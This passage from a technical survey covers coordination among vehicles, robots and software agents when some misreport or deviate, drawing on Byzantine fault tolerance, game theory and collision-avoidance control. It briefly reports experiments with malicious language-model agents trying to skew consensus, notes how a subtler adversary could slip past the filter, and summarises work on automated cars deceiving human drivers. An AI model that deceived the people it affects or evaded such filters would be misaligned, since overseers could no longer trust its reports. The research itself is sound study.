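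*Evaluation of Coordination Strategies for Underground Automated Vehicle Fleets in Mixed Traffic* (Mironenko, Banaee and Loutfi, 2025) used a simulated mine to measure what happens when one vehicle ignores the agreed priority. Three automated trucks, which had priority at crossings, shared the tunnels with a simulated human-driven truck. In many of the 1,700 half-hour runs, the human-driven truck never gave way. The simulation fixed this behaviour in advance, so the simulated driver wasn't weighing gains against risks.

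When the automated trucks carried on as if the rule still held, they completed the most trips but had the most collisions per violation. They had fewer collisions per violation when they gave the offender priority or when the affected trucks stopped until it had passed, but neither response was better than the other on every map.

Both responses began when the offender was 30 metres from the crossing and moving too fast to stop. A truck braking at 0.5 m/s² from its top speed of 5.6 m/s needs about 31 metres to stop. An automated truck at that speed, also 30 metres away, would therefore learn of the violation slightly too late to stop before the crossing, much as A does when B lies at the last moment.

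### Landing slots for air taxis

Air taxis approaching a shared landing site, or vertiport, have a reason to misreport their arrival times, as do cars at a first-come, first-served junction. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) analyses the junction case as a game. *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of air taxis' misreports in 1,000 simulated scenarios.

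Each scenario had five aircraft, with true arrival times spread at random over 10 units of time. A coordinator assigned landing times at least 2 units apart. An aircraft's score was the square of the difference between its assigned and true planned times, and the system's score was the sum over all five. Lower scores were better.

Two of the aircraft could misreport. The study compared four ways in which they might behave:

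- Malicious aircraft together chose the reports that raised the system's cost most.
- Self-interested aircraft each chose the report that minimised their own cost, assuming that the others were honest.
- Random aircraft picked their errors by chance.
- Honest aircraft reported their true times.

The malicious and self-interested aircraft knew everything relevant, including the coordinator's rule and the true arrival times. But no report could be wrong by more than ε, which ranged from 0.25 to 1.25 units across scenarios. The coordinator also had its own surveillance estimate of each arrival time, which was within ε of the truth about 99% of the time, so larger lies would have been easier to spot.

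The simplest coordinator accepted every report and landed the aircraft in the order the reports gave. The robust coordinators discarded any report that differed from the surveillance estimate by more than ε and used the estimate instead. No lie was larger than ε, so this test caught one only when an error in the estimate widened the gap. The robust coordinators therefore also gave each remaining report a trust weight between 0 and 1. The lower the weight, the more they planned for the worst error in the surveillance estimate.

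With honest reports, the simple coordinator had a mean cost of 5.50. Malicious reports raised this by almost half, to 8.18. The robust coordinators reduced the mean cost under malicious reports by 19–26%, to between 6.08 and 6.60, but when everyone was honest their mean cost was 5–11% higher than the simple coordinator's. By the study's estimate, they are worth using if the chance of malicious rather than honest reporting exceeds a threshold of 14–23%, depending on the trust weights. Exact information about which aircraft might lie brought no clear advantage. The coordinator given that information had a mean cost of 6.11 under malicious reports, against 6.08 for one with less accurate weights.

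Against self-interested reports, robust coordination saved only 3–5%, which suggests that selfish lies had done much less damage to begin with. For example, suppose two aircraft are due at 5.0 and 5.2 minutes and must land 2 minutes apart. With honest reports, the simple coordinator assigns 4.1 and 6.1, giving each aircraft a penalty of 0.81. If the second aircraft reports 5.02, the coordinator assigns 4.01 and 6.01. The second aircraft's penalty falls to 0.66, while the total rises only from 1.62 to 1.64. If it instead reports 4.8 to land first, the total rises to 2.50, but its own penalty more than doubles to 1.69. A self-interested aircraft would therefore not report 4.8, though a malicious one would accept the higher penalty.

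All these losses are in efficiency. The coordinator keeps the assigned landing times apart whatever the aircraft report, and the study assumes that every aircraft arrives at its assigned time. Im and colleagues leave disobedience to future work. The results therefore don't cover an aircraft that gets a slot by lying and then can't reach it on time.

### False messages in other experiments

Few other recent experiments give the liar a selfish motive, but some show when a false message threatens safety. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes two attacks on cars that share their speeds and positions by radio. In one, a leading car sends a false speed or position, and the car behind may brake too late. In the other, a car approaching a junction sends false data that makes another car underestimate the danger, which can lead to a side-on collision. Both attacks threaten safety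 because the receiving car uses the false data to decide whether to brake. A self-interested sender would usually avoid such lies because it would be one of the cars hit.

False signals can also make traffic slightly safer. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) considers automated cars that use external displays to mislead human drivers for the drivers' own good. It calculated the effect on encounters between an automated car going straight on and a human driver turning left, measuring the time between one car leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. Among encounters with gaps under 3 seconds, successful deception raised the average gap from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the automated car was meant to go first, and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when the human was. These gains come from calculated trajectories, and the deception was meant to help the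 human driver.

When false information affects only the choice of route, the measured harm is delay. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) simulates an outside attacker who understates travel times on routes through busy links. The model doesn't include collisions. When the attacker understated travel times by 30%, total travel time rose by 6.0%, because the error was small enough for drivers to tolerate. When the attacker understated them by 70%, total travel time rose by only 2.8% on average, because drivers noticed the errors and stopped relying on the guidance.

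## Does protection against malicious agents also cover selfish ones?

A protocol proven to tolerate f malicious agents also tolerates self-interested ones, as long as the two kinds together number no more than f. This is because a malicious agent may do anything, including whatever a self-interested agent would do. But engineers choose f based on how many machines might break or be compromised at the same time, which is usually a small fraction, whereas every agent in a system may be self-interested.

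Raising f, the number of malicious agents a protocol tolerates, to include every agent doesn't work. If agents must agree on a value and can't prove to one another who sent what, they need n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of agents, as Anand and Pappas recall in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026). A group of ten can therefore tolerate at most three malicious agents. Signed messages allow a larger f, but the guarantee only protects agents not counted in f, so it protects no one when f = n.

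Aiyer and colleagues designed the Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model for this situation. It still limits the number of malicious agents but allows any number of self-interested ones. A protocol is BAR-tolerant if its safety and liveness properties hold for every agent that isn't malicious, no matter how self-interested agents deviate from the protocol for gain. In a stricter class of protocols, following the rules exactly is also every self-interested agent's best choice.

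They used the model to build a backup service whose members store one another's files. It tolerates up to (n − 2)/3 malicious members even if all the others are self-interested. But the model assumes that the self-interested members don't collude, since it counts colluders as malicious, and that each expects the malicious members to act in whatever way hurts it most. It also assumes that a trusted authority controls who joins, so nobody can join under many names.

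Selfishness can break a fault-tolerant protocol, even though self-interested agents usually want the outcome that the protocol produces and so might be expected to follow it. Clement, Li and colleagues pointed out in *BAR Primer* (2008) that nobody had documented such a case, then supplied one using a classic broadcast protocol.

### Dolev and Strong's broadcast

In a reliable broadcast, one agent, the leader, sends a value to all the others, and everyone must end up accepting the same thing. The value might be the speed at which a line of cars will travel next. Four requirements apply to the agents that aren't malicious:

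- Validity: if the leader isn't malicious, nobody accepts a value other than the one it sent.
- Integrity: nobody accepts more than one value, or a value that the leader didn't send.
- Agreement: no two agents accept different values.
- Termination: every agent eventually accepts something.

An agent may also accept the verdict "sender faulty", which counts as a value when checking agreement. Termination is a liveness property and the others are safety properties.

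Dolev and Strong's protocol, from 1983, relies on signatures that nobody can forge and messages that always arrive on time. With at most f malicious agents, it takes f + 1 rounds:

1. In round 1, the leader signs its value and sends it to every other agent.
2. In each later round, an agent that has just received a new value adds its own signature and relays the message to everyone who hasn't signed it. A message arriving in round i counts only if it carries i different signatures, starting with the leader's.
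3. After round f + 1, an agent that has seen exactly one value accepts it. An agent that has seen none, or more than one, accepts "sender faulty".

No agent relays more than two values per broadcast, since two values with the same leader's signature already prove that the leader cheated.

Running the protocol for f + 1 rounds prevents malicious agents from withholding a second value and then showing it to a single agent too late for that agent to tell anyone. A message that arrives in round f + 1 needs f + 1 signatures. Only f agents are malicious, so at least one signer is not malicious and has already sent the value to everyone who lacked it.

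### The lazy strategy

Sending messages uses bandwidth, and an agent benefits only from the result of a broadcast. Clement and colleagues considered a lazy agent that relays only as much as necessary. If s agents have already signed a value, the lazy agent sends it to only f + 1 − s of those who haven't. In the last round, when no other agent could complete the broadcast, it sends the value to all of them.

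If only one agent is lazy, all four requirements still hold. Suppose the lazy agent is the first non-malicious agent to get the value. Then all s signers are malicious, so at most f − s other agents are malicious. Among f + 1 − s recipients, at least one is obedient, and that agent relays the value to everyone who still needs it.

Whenever n > f + 2, the lazy agent gets the same benefit with fewer messages, so following Dolev and Strong's protocol is not a Nash equilibrium. But if every self-interested agent is lazy and f is at least 2, agreement can fail.

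An example with five agents shows this. L, P and Q are self-interested, X and Y are malicious, and all five take turns leading. The table counts the messages that one self-interested agent sends in broadcasts with a non-malicious leader.

| | Obedient | Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| When it leads | 4 | 3 |
| When another agent leads | 3 | 2 |
| Total for three broadcasts, one led by each of L, P and Q | 10 | 7 |

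Now suppose that L leads and L, P and Q are all lazy:

1. In round 1, L sends its signed value to P, X and Y.
2. In round 2, P adds its signature. Since L has already signed, P needs only two recipients, and it picks X and Y. Both stay silent.
3. In round 3, nobody has a new value to relay, and Q has received nothing.

L and P accept the value, while Q accepts "sender faulty". If the value were a new speed for a line of cars, two cars would change speed and the third wouldn't.

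In this example the lazy agents make the worst possible choice of recipients. If they choose at random, and X and Y always stay silent, agreement fails in one in six of the broadcasts that L, P or Q leads. A protocol that can withstand two malicious agents can also fail without any, if all five agents are lazy. The leader then leaves one agent out, and the three that get the message each pick two recipients at random from three candidates. The probability that all three miss the agent the leader left out is 1/27.

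Self-interested agents wouldn't necessarily all settle on being lazy. A leader that expected the others to be lazy could send its value to all four of them, so that everyone would have it after round 1, and that may well be worth one extra message. But the designer can no longer count on agents to run the protocol that the proof covers.

### How Just TRB removes the incentive

The repaired protocol is called Just TRB, where TRB stands for terminating reliable broadcast. In the original, if Q receives nothing from P, Q can't tell whether P skipped relaying a message or had none to relay, and P faces no penalty either way.

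Just TRB makes the pattern of messages predictable. In every broadcast, each agent must send exactly two value messages to every agent it is on good terms with. If it has fewer than two real values to send, it sends dummy messages in their place, which take just as many resources to send. A missing message therefore shows that an agent has deviated from the protocol, and the agent that notices permanently stops sending to the offender.

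Shunning alone would give agents a new incentive to misbehave, because an agent could provoke others into shunning it and then have fewer messages to send. Just TRB therefore adds penance messages, which are padded so that they use more bandwidth. If P stops sending to Q, Q shuns P in return, so P receives nothing when Q leads. P must then send a penance message to each of its remaining friends in every broadcast that Q leads.

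The padding is just long enough that a quarrel saves nothing. Take five agents and five broadcasts, with each agent leading once:

| Friends | Value messages | Penance messages | Total cost, in value messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | None | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 3, each costing as much as 3⅓ value messages | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 4, each costing as much as 5 value messages | 40 |

Clement and colleagues prove that following Just TRB is a Nash equilibrium for pessimistic agents if taking part is worthwhile. With five agents, two of them possibly malicious, the benefit of four successful broadcasts, plus the bonus an agent gets when the others accept its own value, must be worth at least 40 messages. An obedient agent in the original protocol sends 16 over the same five broadcasts if nobody misbehaves, so the repair makes the burden of taking part two and a half times as large.

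Abraham and colleagues note that several systems of this type waste bandwidth on garbage data and don't let members join or leave freely. Fixed membership is a serious limitation in traffic, where two cars at a crossing may never meet again. Shunning hurts only an agent that will need the others again, and the proof assumes an endless series of broadcasts among the same agents.

### Colluders and trusted mediators

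In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating alone, but cars in the same fleet could deviate together. Abraham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which everyone picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two each get a payoff of 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two agents can gain by switching to 1 together.

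An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no group of up to k agents can gain by changing their strategies together. It is *t-immune* if up to t agents can't make the others worse off, however they behave. An equilibrium can have one property without the other. Suppose several agents are bargaining, and each gets 2 if they all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group can gain by leaving, but a single agent who leaves anyway reduces the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

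Abraham and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2006 as *(k, t)-robustness*. It requires that up to k colluders can't gain by departing from the protocol, even with help from up to t malicious agents, and that the malicious agents can't hurt the others. The condition on colluders is uᵢ(σ_C, τ_T) ≥ uᵢ(φ_C, τ_T) for every member i of every group C of up to k agents. Here σ_C means that the group follows the protocol, φ_C is any other plan it might adopt, and τ_T is anything that a separate set T of up to t malicious agents might do. All other agents follow the protocol. Not even one member may gain, because that member might control the others or pay them, as a fleet owner could.

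The same paper examines when agents can manage without a trusted mediator. A mediator collects messages and gives each agent private advice, but can't force anyone to take it. In the game between cars A and B, a mediator could toss a coin, then tell one car to cross and the other to wait. Neither would gain by disobeying, and each would go first half the time. An intersection manager has a similar role. Without a mediator, agents can try to generate the same advice by exchanging messages before they act.

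They can always do so if n > 3(k + t) and messages travel in synchronised rounds. Fewer agents are enough with extra tools. For example, n > 3t + 2k suffices if the agents can deter colluders by threatening to punish them.

If messages can take arbitrarily long, the requirement rises to n > 4(k + t). The other agents can't distinguish an agent whose messages are slow from a malicious agent that has gone silent, so they must be able to finish without it. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, proved that this bound is tight: with fewer agents, some equilibria require the mediator. To withstand two colluders and one malicious agent, a group needs at least 10 members in the synchronous case and 13 in the asynchronous one.

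Cars A and B are too few to meet either bound, since the synchronous bound requires four agents even when k = 1 and t = 0. They may still coordinate, because a rule such as "the car on the right goes first" needs no mediator. The theorems also cover games in which all players move once, at the same time, whereas drivers keep adjusting to one another.

In *A Theory of BAR Games*, Clement, Napper and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Suppose a protocol tells agent i to send a message to agent j, sending messages lowers the sender's utility, and the system can succeed without any one agent. If j has crashed, i does better by not sending the message. But (k, t)-robustness requires following the protocol to be i's best choice whatever the malicious or broken agents do. So if k and t are both at least 1, the only (k, t)-robust equilibrium is the trivial one in which nobody sends anything,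 however many agents there are. If sending messages doesn't lower utility, Dolev and Strong's protocol is (k, t)-robust.

One way round this is to assume pessimistic agents, as Just TRB does. Another is to accept an approximate equilibrium, in which an agent can gain only a little by departing from the protocol. Abraham and colleagues describe a live-streaming system that limits this gain to about 10%. An approximate equilibrium seems reasonable for radio messages between cars, because sending one is a tiny burden compared with losing a turn. But the objection still applies to any favour that is much more burdensome than sending a message, such as leaving a gap for a car that may never use it.

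### Caps on deviants in vehicle networks

Connected vehicles can settle on a common speed by repeatedly averaging the values their neighbours send. A car that never changes its value can pull all the others towards that value. Resilient consensus algorithms prevent this by filtering the values each agent receives. In the version that *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) applies to robots, each robot discards up to F values above its own and up to F below, then averages the rest, where F is the assumed maximum number of malicious robots.

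The filter can also discard values from honest cars. Suppose one group of cars is travelling at 80 km/h and another at 90, and each car hears from only F cars in the other group. Every car discards the other group's values as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though no car is malicious.

To prevent this, the network needs enough links between groups. If each car may have up to F malicious neighbours, a (2F + 1)-robust network is sufficient. This means that for any two separate groups of cars, at least one group contains a car that hears 2F + 1 or more cars outside its own group. Up to F of those may be malicious, and the filter may discard F values, which still leaves one. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) shows that a network can fail even if it is hard to disconnect, and that some 2F-robust networks also fail.

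Tolerating more faulty agents requires many more communication links. In a line of vehicles that each communicate with their k nearest neighbours, the vehicles can still reach agreement with up to ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ faulty vehicles in any neighbourhood, according to *Resilient Estimation and Control on k-Nearest Neighbor Platoons* (2018). Tolerating one faulty neighbour requires k = 3, and tolerating five requires k = 11.

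*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) notes that if the cap applies to the whole network, F can't exceed ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋. A network of ten cars can therefore tolerate at most four malicious ones, even if every car hears every other. *Resilient Coordinated Movement of Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adds safe following distances to the problem, but still assumes that the vehicles know the cap.

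Such a cap makes sense when cars fail independently. If each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, about one in four trillion groups of ten contains five or more faulty cars. Now suppose one manufacturer makes 30% of the cars on the road and, because its customers like to arrive early, updates them all to always propose a speed of 100 km/h. If makes mix at random, about 15% of groups of ten contain at least five updated cars. In those groups, each honest car discards only four of the inflated values, keeps at least one, and gradually speeds up.

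*A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) explains that fewer links would be needed if there were vehicles that everyone could trust. A car that controls its motion to allow for the worst its neighbours could do doesn't need a cap.

Exceeding the cap removes the guarantee, but failure isn't certain. Anand and Pappas tested groups of 15 honest agents, each run by a small language model, alongside varying numbers of malicious ones. The agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. In theory, a suitable algorithm can cope with up to seven malicious agents. Without a filter, the honest agents often failed to agree even when fewer than seven malicious agents were present, and with four they agreed in three of ten trials. With a filter, they agreed in all ten, and the filter kept working with more than seven malicious agents.

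The malicious agents in this experiment pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. Anand and Pappas warn that a subtler adversary could stay within the honest agents' range. A self-interested agent might do that without trying to evade the filter, because it may only want to exaggerate modestly.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that groups of language-model agents often failed to agree even when no agent was malicious or had a preference about which value was chosen. Most failures were losses of liveness, such as timeouts, rather than agreement on a corrupted value.

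### Fines, audits and rewards for betrayal

Much recent work on consensus among self-interested agents concerns blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose participants vote on each new block of transactions. Participants are supposed to check a block before voting for it, but checking takes effort, so each would rather leave it to the others, which is the lazy strategy again. In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024) find that honest checking is almost never an equilibrium in a standard protocol. It becomes one if participants are fined when they are seen departing from the protocol, and it remains one if the numbers of malicious and self-interested agents change slightly. If the designer also plants errors to catch voters who don't check, honest checking remains an equilibrium for any numbers of these agents below set thresholds.

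An audit can discourage exaggeration in a similar way. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Byzantine*, model company departments that overstate their needs and are later penalized in proportion to the square of the error. If exaggerating by β gains a department gβ and brings a penalty of λβ², the department does best by exaggerating by g/(2λ). Doubling the penalty rate λ halves this exaggeration, but no finite rate eliminates it. Zhang and Liu tested the scheme only in simulation and say its benefits depend on their chosen parameters.

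Other protocols allow larger coalitions to form but stop them from succeeding. For a system of 5f + 1 agents, *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) adds a final round in which a decision needs 4f + 1 supporters. Two conflicting decisions would need at least 3f + 1 agents to support both, so a coalition of up to 3f, about 60% of the agents, can't cause a disagreement, whatever its motives. The added round protects only safety, because f + 1 agents can block every decision by withholding their support.

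For coalitions of up to about 73%, *SNARE* relies on rewards for betrayal, an idea from an earlier protocol called TRAP. Every agent pays a deposit. Before a decision becomes final, each agent submits an encrypted message, which may contain proof that coalition members signed contradictory statements. The agents reveal their decryption keys only after the messages are in, so the coalition can't see in time who has betrayed it. The cheaters lose their deposits, and one of the betrayers receives a reward from those deposits. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh calculate that deposits of less than 0.5% of the potential gain are enough.

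*STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) extends the approach to agents that reach decisions repeatedly and learn from earlier rounds. Its protocol needs only slightly more than a third of participants to be honest, if everyone deposits enough relative to the money they could spend twice. If an attack still succeeds, the honest participants eventually receive proof of the cheating and all keep the same version of the ledger. Vehicles can't recover this way, because proof that a car cheated doesn't undo a collision.

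## Can a vehicle stay safe without trusting the others?

A car can protect itself from false reports, such as a made-up token count or arrival time, by ignoring messages and acting only on what its own sensors measure. But it must still assume something about how the others will move, because whether two cars collide depends on both of them. Assuming a lot of cooperation lets it drive much closer to others than assuming none, but it risks a collision if they don't cooperate.

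### Splitting the correction in half

In reciprocal collision avoidance, two agents on a collision course each make half of the change needed to miss each other. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the case in which everyone cooperates. The best-known version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), needs no central controller. Each robot observes the other's position and velocity, works out the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision, and makes half of that change, relying on the other robot to make the other half.

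Suppose two delivery robots, each 1 metre wide, approach each other head-on and will meet in 4 seconds. Their centres must be 1 metre apart sideways when they pass, so the robots need to move apart at 0.25 m/s, with each contributing 0.125 m/s. If one of them drives straight, the other has moved only half a metre sideways when they meet, and they collide.

A robot that recalculates on the way does better, because each time it makes half of the remaining change. With four evenly spaced calculations, it moves 94 centimetres and the robots only clip each other. In this example, n calculations leave it 1/2ⁿ metres short, so after ten the shortfall is about a millimetre, which a small safety margin would cover. If there is enough time, the obedient robot does all the swerving while the uncooperative one keeps its straight path. The half share is therefore most dangerous when the other robot stops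 cooperating late, or when the obedient robot can't swerve any harder.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h that gives each situation a number, which is negative if the situation is unsafe and zero or positive if it is safe. The controller may let h fall, but only at a limited rate:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance in metres between two robots beyond the safe minimum, and α is 0.5 per second. With 10 metres to spare, the distance may shrink at up to 5 m/s. With 2 metres to spare, it may shrink at only 1 m/s, and with none it may not shrink. So h never becomes negative, which makes "h ≥ 0" an invariant. At each moment, the controller looks at the actions that satisfy the condition and chooses the one closest to the robot's planned action.

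Both robots affect the distance between them, so the condition involves both of their actions. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, use the squared distance between the robots' centres, minus the square of the minimum distance, as h. Their robots control acceleration, which changes the distance only with a delay, so the condition also takes account of how fast ḣ is changing. For robots i and j, it becomes:

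a + b(uᵢ − uⱼ) ≥ 0

Robots i and j have accelerations uᵢ and uⱼ. The number a depends on their positions and velocities and roughly measures how much room they have. The vector b points from j to i, so a positive buᵢ means i is accelerating away from j.

If the robots can't communicate, each might assume the other's acceleration is zero. Robot i then checks that a + buᵢ ≥ 0, and robot j checks that a − buⱼ ≥ 0. Suppose the robots move along a line, with a = 1 and b = 1. If robot i picks uᵢ = −1 and robot j picks uⱼ = 1, both checks give 1 − 1 = 0 and pass. But the joint condition gives 1 + (−1 − 1) = −1 and fails, because each robot has used all the available room.

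Two robots can collide under this rule, even though each takes full responsibility for avoiding the other. In a simulation by Jankovic and Santillo, two robots following it collided while crossing paths. Each had judged it safe to accelerate, and recalculating every 50 milliseconds did not prevent the crash.

The robots can avoid this by each using only half of a. Robot i checks that ½a + buᵢ ≥ 0, and robot j checks that ½a − buⱼ ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives the joint condition, so the robots are safe if both checks pass. In the example, i may not go below −½ and j may not go above ½. If i picks −½ but j ignores its limit and picks 1, the left side of the joint condition is 1 + (−½ − 1) = −½, which is negative, so safety is no longer guaranteed.

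Even a robot that follows the protocol may be unable to do its half. In another simulation, two robots passed a stationary third from opposite directions. No acceleration satisfied both of the stationary robot's conditions, and braking didn't help because it was already stopped. The other two relied on it to do its half, and collisions followed.

Robots that communicate can share the work more flexibly. In *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) let neighbours exchange extra variables that determine how much each contributes to meeting a shared condition. They prove that the robots avoid collisions and reach their target area even as communication links appear and disappear. But this requires more trust than a fixed half share, because a robot that agreed to contribute most of a correction and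 then didn't would leave more than half of it undone.

A robot can also correct for what the others actually do. In Jankovic and Santillo's predictor-corrector method, each robot calculates an action for every robot, compares its predictions with the others' observed accelerations, and allows for the difference in its next calculation. If one of two robots doesn't cooperate, the other takes full responsibility for avoiding a collision, and the remaining error shrinks as updates become more frequent. Jankovic and Santillo have no general proof for larger groups.

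They compared these methods in 100 simulated runs with five robots in a small circular area. The overlaps below come from converting their worst value of h into a distance.

| Method | Deepest overlap, as a share of a robot's diameter | Runs that ended in gridlock | Mean time for the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central computer | Under 0.01% | 0 | 13.0 s |
| Others treated as passive | 9% | 3 | 17.4 s |
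| Half share each | 5% | 4 | 17.3 s |
| Predictor-corrector | Under 0.1% | 0 | 12.8 s |

Adding a safety margin based on each method's worst violation stopped the collisions under the passive and half-share rules. But it raised gridlocked runs from 3 to 11 under the passive rule and from 4 to 5 under the half-share rule. In each run, all five robots used the same method, so these figures show the effect of not communicating but not the effect of selfishness.

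### Preparing for the worst

Robot i can instead assume that robot j will do whatever is worst for i. If j can accelerate at no more than 1 in either direction, i subtracts |b|, the most harm j could do, and checks that a + buᵢ − |b| ≥ 0. With the same numbers as before, i may no longer accelerate towards j at all.

| What i assumes about j | Lowest uᵢ allowed | Joint condition if j picks uⱼ = 1 |
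|---|---|---|
| j is passive | −1 | −1 (fails) |
| j does its half | −½ | −½ (fails) |
| j may do anything up to its limit | 0 | 0 (holds) |

This works whether j is obedient, self-interested or malicious, but it takes more room. If j could accelerate at 2, i would have to accelerate away at 1. If i could accelerate at only ½, i would have no safe action left. To prevent this, i must respond earlier, while a is still large, which means keeping further away from j.

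Barthel Sorensen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for aircraft. Their adversarial barrier function keeps an aircraft safe against any move the others can physically make, as long as the controller can always find an action that satisfies the barrier condition. They measure the safety margin in time instead of distance, as how soon another aircraft could hit this one if it tried as hard as possible while this one flew straight. The controller keeps that time above a set threshold.

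Calculating the worst possible pursuit takes too long in flight, so the tested version uses a neural network to estimate the time left under one particular pursuit strategy. The proof doesn't cover this version, because a pursuer might use another strategy and the network sometimes overestimates the time left.

In simulations, eight aircraft flew to separate waypoints for 50,000 seconds, with and without three pursuers trying to hit them. The slower pursuers had 0.9 times the aircraft's top speed, and the faster ones had 1.5 times. The table gives collisions per 100 seconds.

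| Controller | No pursuers | Slower pursuers | Faster pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision avoidance | 0.170 | 5.10 | 6.69 |
| Barrier based on distance | 0.034 | 0.240 | 5.08 |
| Barrier based on time | 0.012 | 0.100 | 2.54 |

The faster pursuers often caught the aircraft, which could neither outrun them nor always turn away in time. Avoiding them also took space and time. With the time-based barrier, the aircraft's median distance from the centre of the area rose from 4.68 km without pursuers to 6.40 km with fast ones. The number of waypoints each aircraft reached per 100 seconds fell from 1.99 to 1.27.

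Self-interested agents also want to avoid a crash, so much of the space that a worst-case method requires protects only against malicious or broken agents.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the least space a vehicle needs to stay safe in the worst case. It treats an encounter as a game in which one vehicle tries to keep the two apart and the other tries to bring them together. It works backwards from collisions, solving a partial differential equation for V(x), the closest the vehicles will come if they start in situation x and both play perfectly. If V(x) is greater than the collision distance, the first vehicle has a safe reply to every move the other can make. Unlike the time measure used by Barthel Sorensen and colleagues, this calculation allows both vehicles to react.

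The drawback is the amount of computation. Storing V on a grid with 100 values per variable takes a million entries for three variables and a trillion for six. The method therefore suits pairs of vehicles better than large groups. But checking pairs isn't always enough, because a vehicle that could escape either one of two others alone may still be trapped between them.

### Adjusting the margin to observed behaviour

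A vehicle could save space by being cautious only around vehicles that seem untrustworthy. In a control barrier function, α sets how quickly the safety margin may shrink. With 2 metres to spare, α = 0.8 lets two vehicles close at up to 1.6 m/s, and α = 2 allows 4 m/s. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) gives each neighbour its own α and adjusts it according to how that neighbour moves.

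They distinguish cooperative robots, uncooperative robots that pursue their own task and ignore everyone else, and adversarial robots that try to collide. A robot doesn't know which kind it is facing, so it gives each neighbour a trust score ρ between −1 and 1:

- ρ = (m − m₀)θ if m ≥ m₀
- ρ = (m − m₀)(1 − θ) if m < m₀

Here m measures how much room the neighbour's movement leaves, and m₀ is the minimum the robot requires. θ is higher when the neighbour turns further away than its expected route requires. All three lie between 0 and 1. Suppose m₀ is 0.5. A neighbour with m = 0.8 and θ = 0.6 scores 0.18, so α rises and the robot lets it come closer. A neighbour with m = 0.3 and θ = 0.2 scores −0.16, so α falls.

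In the simulation, three robots had to cross an area with one adversarial and two uncooperative robots. Every α started at 0.8. When trust scores adjusted α, all three robots stayed close to their planned paths and reached their goals. When α was fixed, they strayed far from those paths and didn't reach their goals.

Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, ran a similar comparison in which the fixed controller with α at 0.8 eventually had no action that satisfied all its conditions. Even when they gave it the identities of the cooperative robots and set α to 2.0 for those, it steered so far away from the other robots that it missed its goals. These are single scenarios, so they show that the method can help but not how often.

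Misplaced trust doesn't directly break the guarantee, because h must stay at or above zero for every value of α. But a robot that has let a neighbour come close has less room to react if the neighbour changes its behaviour, and may be unable to brake or turn hard enough. The 2022 definition assumes unlimited control over the robot's motion. The 2023 version allows for limits by checking that a safe action will still exist one time step ahead. Both versions assume the robot observes the others perfectly and knows how much their motion can change between observations.

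Neither study tests a neighbour that gives way a few times to earn trust and then cuts in, as a self-interested driver might. The score can also make an obedient robot look uncooperative when it swerves towards one robot to avoid another.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with a mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), starts from the observation that no car can guarantee it will never be in a collision. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it.

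Their aim is that a car should never *cause* a collision. They base this on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns that duty into five rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
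5. Avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a minimum distance from the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / 2b_gentle − v_f² / 2b_hard

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is now the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_hard, and that the rear car accelerates at up to a_acc while it responds, then brakes at b_gentle or harder.

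Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s²:

- While responding, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² ≈ 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s.
- It then needs 21.5² / 8 ≈ 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

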